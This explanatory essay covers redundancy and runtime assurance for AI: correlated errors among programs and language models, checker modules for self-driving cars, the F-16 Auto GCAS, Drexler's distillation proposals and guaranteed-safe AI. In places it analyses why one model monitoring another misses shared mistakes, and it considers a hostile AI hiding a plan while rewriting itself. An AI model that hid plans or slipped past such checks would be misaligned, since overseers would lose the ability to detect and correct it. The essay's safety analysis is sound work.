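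In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the machine uses the answer that most of them give. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

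Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without communicating. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They limited their conclusion to this one small problem. They concluded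 that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

### Shared mistakes in AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

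The same experiment provides the best reply to the objection. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs decide by majority vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Redundancy can therefore help even when failures are far from independent. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the benefit, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and a majority vote easily removes a mistake that only one program makes. Voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

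Language models also tend to agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but shared errors are a problem for a safety engineer whatever their cause.

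Suppose a second model checks the first by answering the same question and comparing answers. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, it will approve 30 per cent of the first model's mistakes. The safety module in the earlier calculation could miss at most 0.1 per cent.

A confidence score may not help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four models in the comparison got six of them wrong. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they mostly did so with high confidence. The sample was small, and the result of at least one comparison could have been due to chance.

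A safety module has an advantage over these examples because it does not have to do the same job as the system it checks. The students and the coding agents all solved one problem from one specification, so they all faced the same difficult geometry. A module that measures the gap to cross traffic does not interpret the officer's gesture, so an ambiguous gesture cannot confuse it. For errors of judgment, the figure that assumes independence may be roughly right, as long as the bad judgment leads to something the module can measure. For errors of sensing, the two parts are independent only if they have different sensors.

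Different sensors can also check each other. *Connected Dependability Cage* reports a demonstration with a Volkswagen ID.3 in which a poster entered the zone that the car had to keep clear, and a monitor raised an alarm because the sensors gave inconsistent results. The demonstration shows how the method works but cannot give a miss rate.

Confirming a miss rate of one in 1,000 on the road would take about 3,000 errors, which at one error per 10,000 hours means 30 million hours of driving. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week and an assumed average of 20 mph, would need nearly three years, and the software would change many times before then. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at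 very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak. A simulator can produce errors much faster, but it includes only the common causes its designers thought of.

### What a check costs

Checking that a list is sorted takes far less work than sorting it. The argument for hybrids depends on the same being true of driving, and that varies with the property the module has to check. Suppose a delivery van has to visit 15 places and return to where it started. Confirming that a proposed route is under 100 kilometres takes 15 additions, but confirming that no shorter route exists could mean comparing about 654 billion routes by the most direct method. A safety module can need little computation because it only tests whether a trajectory is safe enough, which is like checking a route's length.

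Some answers have no short test of either kind. Knight and Leveson could not check a million launch decisions by hand, so they compared them with those of a 28th program, another complete solution to the problem that had already been through several million tests and a detailed review. If that program had shared a mistake with all the students' programs, the comparison would not have revealed it.

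On the road, the cost rises as the property becomes harder to state and observe:

| What the module has to check | Can engineers state it exactly? | Can sensors observe it? | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gap to the car ahead is long enough | Yes | Yes, if they detect the car | One short formula per vehicle |
| Whether a crowd will stay out of the car's path | Yes, but it concerns the future | They can observe where people are, not what they will do | A worst-case limit, or a model of how people behave |
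| Whether the officer's wave is meant for this car | Not in terms of distances and speeds | Only indirectly, from gaze, gesture and uniform | An interpretation of the scene |

In crowds, a check that takes little computation starts to limit the range of situations the car can handle. If 20 people on a pavement can each stand still, walk along the kerb or step into the road, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A module can avoid searching them by treating each person separately and assuming the worst. But someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds. A car driving a metre from a busy pavement would therefore fail the check constantly, and would hardly move in a shopping street.

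To let the car through, the module has to assume that most people on a pavement will stay there. This assumption still takes little computation, but it is wrong about a child chasing a ball. To treat that child differently from a man reading his phone at a bus stop, the module has to interpret posture, attention and what is happening around them, so it begins to need the abilities of the system it is checking.

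For the officer's wave, the general system could send evidence with its proposal, as in certified control, and the module could confirm that a person is standing in the junction, that the person's arm moved, and that the cross traffic has stopped. But a construction worker waving to a colleague might pass all three tests. To rule out the worker, the module would need to recognise uniforms and tell where someone is looking, which would make it nearly a second VLM.

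Adding a second VLM to check the first might roughly double the computing cost, which a robotaxi company could perhaps afford. Reliability is the more serious problem, because nobody could prove the second model correct, and it would probably share some of the first model's mistakes.

It could also reduce the hybrid's breadth. Kim and colleagues found that a language model grading others underrates those more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever it is mistaken. In a car, a checker that interpreted the officer less well than the general system would sometimes veto a correct interpretation. The hybrid would then handle unusual scenes no better than the weaker of the two models.

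Even monitoring a narrow component can require broad knowledge. Zimmermann and colleagues' failure predictor depends on DINO, a general vision model, to predict when a specialised detector is likely to miss somebody. The general system supervises the narrow one, the reverse of their roles in premise 3.

The best reply is to leave the meaning of a scene unchecked and limit what happens if the general system has misread it. The module can require the car to enter the junction at no more than 10 km/h, and only while the cross traffic can keep a safe distance, without deciding whether the officer waved at this car. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car can then stop in about 2.4 metres. If the wave was for someone else, the result is probably a traffic offence or a delay rather than a serious crash. The module needs little computation to check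 all of this.

Slowing down as a precaution works when a lower speed makes a mistake less harmful, as it does at most junctions. It would also make passing a school bus less dangerous, although the car would still be breaking the law. It does not work for the burning vehicle, because it would keep the passengers near the fire for longer. A car that takes 40 metres to pass the fire is close to it for about 3 seconds at 50 km/h and for more than 14 seconds at 10 km/h.

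## The same division of work outside driving

City streets are a difficult setting for a safety module, partly because braking, its usual response, can itself cause harm. Fighter aircraft are an easier setting because a pilot about to hit the ground can nearly always escape by climbing. Engineers have built a module whose only function is to perform that climb.

### Pulling up at the last moment

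Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s to prevent these crashes.

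Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how Auto GCAS works. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a ground profile from a stored map of terrain heights. The prediction must include the recovery manoeuvre, because the aircraft keeps losing height until it levels out. When the predicted trajectory touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

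Simple geometry shows roughly when the autopilot has to act. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *γ* towards flat ground, and the roll takes *t* seconds, the height it needs is

*h* = *vt* sin *γ* + *v*²(1 − cos *γ*)/(4*g*)

The first term is the height lost during the roll and the second is the height lost during the pull. (One of the five g only offsets gravity, which leaves about four to bend the path upwards.) At 250 metres per second, with a one-second roll:

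| Dive angle | Height needed | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 180 m | 2.1 seconds |
| 45° | 640 m | 3.6 seconds |
| 60° | 1,010 m | 4.7 seconds |

Until that moment, the pilot can do anything. This is close to the switching rule of the Simplex architecture, with the pilot as the complex controller.

In May 2016 a trainee F-16 pilot blacked out over Arizona in a turn of more than 8 g. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports that the aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The trainee woke, saw the ground approaching and pulled back on the stick, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had already begun to right the aircraft.

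### Doing nothing when in doubt

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that the danger is real or that acting would make things safer.

Certified control for cars has the opposite default. Its monitor blocks the car unless the controller shows that the way ahead is clear. The fighter's default of not intervening suits a pilot whose job includes deliberately flying low and close to other aircraft. Needless climbs would spoil missions, could disorient the pilot, and could lead a pilot to distrust the system and override it. But this default also means the system will sometimes fail to intervene when it could have prevented a crash.

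The Air Force finished testing in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If real emergencies resemble those tests, this record gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail. That is a strong result for a test programme, but weaker assurance than the proofs available for some small controllers.

### Counting the pilots saved

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated those numbers when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

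Either count is higher than the Air Force's forecast, made around 2016, of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service. But deciding what counts as a save takes judgement. The Arizona trainee was pulling up himself by the end, and might or might not have recovered without the software. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves in another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of them.

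The count of saves also omits flying hours, so it doesn't give a rate. The Air Force had relied on counts without rates before, when it shelved the system in the 1990s. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician who reviewed the programme from 2003, found that the study he was given had no denominators. He added flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from slow human reactions or incapacitated pilots, not from combat or mechanical faults. A comparable study today would compare ground collisions per flying hour before and after installation. FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 version has had no ground collisions since the system was introduced, which is more informative than the number of saves, although it gives no flying hours either.

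### What the aviation standard asks for

Engineers have written a general standard for this kind of design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, covers runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe by monitoring it as it runs. It applies to any "complex function", including machine learning, that has not gone through aviation's usual checks. Its first worked example is ground-collision avoidance, with the pilot as the complex function.

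Four other components surround the complex function, and engineers must assure each of them to a level that a safety assessment sets:

- An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values.
- A safety monitor watches for behaviour that would take the aircraft out of a safe state.
- One or more recovery functions can take over.
- A switch makes sure that exactly one source is in command at any time.

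Designers must also work out when the arrangement protects the aircraft. It does so only in conditions where some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. If an aircraft is flying too slowly to pull 5 g, for example, its monitor might predict a crash that the recovery function cannot prevent. ASTM forbids using the system outside the protected conditions.

There are two limits inside the protected set. Crossing the inner limit triggers a recovery, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as the heights in the table above do for a dive.

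The ASTM standard lets a company upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, as Simplex does. But ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a badly designed complex function. The standard recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not require one, whereas in Auto GCAS, avoiding needless climbs takes priority over saving the aircraft.

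The requirement that recovery functions accept only assured data would be the hardest to meet in a car. An F-16 can get most of the data it needs from its navigation system and a map. A car needs the positions of pedestrians, and checking that each reported position is plausible will not reveal a pedestrian the sensing software missed.

### Why the ground is easier than a street

Unlike a pedestrian, the ground does not move, so engineers can map it years before the flight and have no behaviour to predict. A single comparison of heights defines the harm, which is contact with the ground, and the escape route is the same every time. The map may, however, leave out a new crane or mast.

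Handling a second hazard complicates the design. The Air Force has a sister system that avoids other aircraft, but a pilot who dives to avoid one may hit the ground. Engineers therefore had to combine the two systems in a third, which accounts for terrain when manoeuvring to avoid other aircraft. ASTM's standard allows several runtime-assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to issue the same command, a condition that Uber's and Volvo's braking systems would have failed in Tempe.

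Another aviation system, Garmin's Autoland, has a larger fallback than a single climb and can land a light aircraft by itself. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, when a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure and Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but they let the system land the aircraft near Denver because of cloud, mountains and ice.

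The trigger was simple because a sensor can measure cabin pressure directly, but the recovery required flying all the way to a runway. A fallback can therefore be a large task and still work, at least in airspace with surveyed runways and controllers who can clear other traffic. A car crossing two lanes to reach the hard shoulder doesn't have that kind of support.

### Using a general system to build narrow ones

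In each of these aircraft, the general system is the pilot on board. The building arrangement differs in that the general system is not deployed with the narrow module. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an ambitious version of this arrangement for AI systems far more capable than people.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes that an AI can already write better AIs, and that nobody understands what it contains. He would use it as follows:

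1. Ask the AI to rewrite itself to be as small as possible, with the condition that the result can still learn whatever it is taught. (MDL stands for minimum description length.)
2. Give the small learner only the knowledge that one job requires, and keep a record of what it receives.
3. If the job needs no further learning, shrink the specialist again to remove its ability to learn.
4. Restore a saved copy between tasks, so that it does not accumulate information from them.

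Waymo's distillation trains a small model to copy what a large one does. Drexler's removes what the large one knows.

The first step works because facts take up space and are easy to teach again later. A learner does not need to store a vocabulary, for example, and without information about the world it could not guess whether people speak Chinese or Klingon. Drexler applies the same reasoning to dangerous plans. A plan to act in the outside world has to contain facts about that world, so shrinking the system should remove such plans.

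Drexler considered the objection that a hostile AI might hide a plan inside structures that the learner needs. He answered that the process can build new, compact structures for the same function and discard the old ones without anyone having to understand them. This assumes that the AI building the new structures is honest. He suggested starting again from an earlier version that posed no such problem, which is possible only if somebody kept one and can tell that it was harmless.

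Drexler's examples of specialists include theorem provers and designers of hypersonic aircraft. These suit distillation because mathematics and aerodynamics contain little information about people or politics. Traffic suits it less because a specialist in police gestures would need to learn what officers wear, how they wave and who else waves in the street, which is the sort of knowledge that distillation removes. Drexler also warned that it can be very hard to judge what a system might infer from everyday knowledge, and that safe components can form a risky system when combined.

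Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea to the whole economy under the name Comprehensive AI Services. AI systems provide services such as translation or engineering design, and one of the services is developing new ones. The collection can eventually do almost anything, so it has general intelligence, but no single product needs to be a general agent with its own goals. By then, Drexler was also less worried about systems having broad knowledge. He argued that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge, and that a translation system gets better by knowing a lot about the world.

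### Would a general agent be cheaper?

Critics object that customers will prefer general agents. A developer can sell the same agent to everybody. The agent carries lessons from one task to the next and can start on a problem that nobody has built a service for. General-purpose processors displaced special-purpose circuits for similar reasons. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act on their own will also be more capable, partly because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute next.

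Drexler replied that AI systems provide value through services, so an agent that could do everything would add little to a full set of services. He thought such an agent would also be more complex to build and harder to align with human goals.

The cost side of this dispute depends on how often a task recurs. Suppose a specialist costs *F* to build and *s* each time it runs, while a general agent costs *g* each time. The specialist becomes cheaper after

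*N* = *F*/(*g* − *s*)

uses. If it costs £1 million to build and saves 10p per use, it pays for itself after ten million uses. A braking module that checks ten trajectories a second gets there in about 280 hours of driving. A module for officers who contradict traffic lights might never get there.

Better AI could favor either specialists or general systems. If general systems make specialists cheap to develop, *F* falls, and Drexler's world looks more likely. If general systems become cheap to run, the gap between *g* and *s* shrinks, and the case for a specialist would have to rest on safety. The popularity of general chatbots and coding agents so far supports the critics, though it is weaker evidence about machines that can injure people.

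Drexler's reply on capability is also incomplete, because the building arrangement works best for problems that somebody can foresee. A development service could produce a new module for a new kind of junction, but not in the six seconds before the car has to brake.

### Proving a system safe against a model

A third proposal tries to extend the proofs of control engineering to very capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Stuart Russell, describe three components:

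- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

For the car approaching the wall, the world model was the equation for braking distance, the specification was that the car must not touch the wall, and the verifier was one line of arithmetic. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty, such as less than one chance in a billion per hour of violating the specification.

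The proposal is a hybrid because general AI can help write the model, search for a good plan and look for the proof, while a small, trusted program checks the result. As with the unverified sorter, nobody needs to trust the system that found the answer.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The programme has funded mathematical tools for writing such models and work on possible uses, including energy networks. A convincing demonstration would need a capable AI to do a useful job under a specification that outsiders accept. The earlier systems that have a model, a specification and a proof, such as the simulated F-16s and the racing car, each do one small job.

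### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that the method can go much further. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can describe or measure a human body or a society accurately enough for the proof to apply to them. A model of a drug's effects would have to cover interactions that biologists have not discovered yet, and a model of what happens after an AI publishes an article would have to predict how readers would respond.

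Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an incomplete model can still be useful. It can allow for a range of possibilities where details are unknown, as RSS does for the braking of the car in front. Engineers can also monitor whether the world still matches the model, and switch to a safe fallback when it does not.

How far this goes depends on the second of two numbers. If the proof limits the chance of harm to *ε* while the model holds, and the model fails undetected with probability *δ*, then

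P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δ*

A proof that the chance of failure is one in a billion per hour is of little use if the model it relies on is wrong once in 10,000 hours and nobody notices. Allowing for more possibilities lowers *δ* but also reduces breadth, as it did for the car beside the crowded pavement.

The answer is therefore persuasive for machines with known physics and a few quantities to measure. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to people, because a model with assumptions cautious enough to cover everything a reader might do with a response would rule out almost every response.

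### Three tests for a new task

The cases differ mainly in whether engineers can define the harm exactly, whether the module can detect it coming in time, and whether there is something safe to do instead.

| Task | Can engineers state the harm? | Can the module observe it in time? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying near the ground | Yes, as contact with terrain | Yes, if the map and position are right | Nearly always: climb |
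| Giving morphine by pump | Yes, as too large a dose over time | Mostly, from the pump's own records | Withhold the dose, though the patient stays in pain |
| Proving theorems | Yes, as an invalid step | Yes, with a proof checker | Return no answer |
| Following another car | Yes, as too short a gap | Yes, if the sensors detect the car | Usually: brake |
| Obeying a police officer | Not in distances and speeds | Only by interpreting the scene | Often: wait, unless an ambulance is behind |
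| Advising a person in distress | Only roughly | Often not until much later | None that is clearly safe, since refusing can also do harm |

Theorem proving does well on all three, which helps explain why Drexler could use it as an example of a specialist with enormous ability and little risk. It needs no recovery manoeuvre because the system takes no action in the world while the checker runs.

Designers can sometimes change a task so that it passes. A speed limit for a car that follows an officer's wave replaces a harm that nobody can define with one that a module can measure, and so does the cap on morphine doses. The task in the last row is hard to change this way. A module could perfectly enforce a company's ban on certain words or topics in its AI's advice, but harmful advice can use ordinary words, and a person in distress may need to talk about a banned topic.
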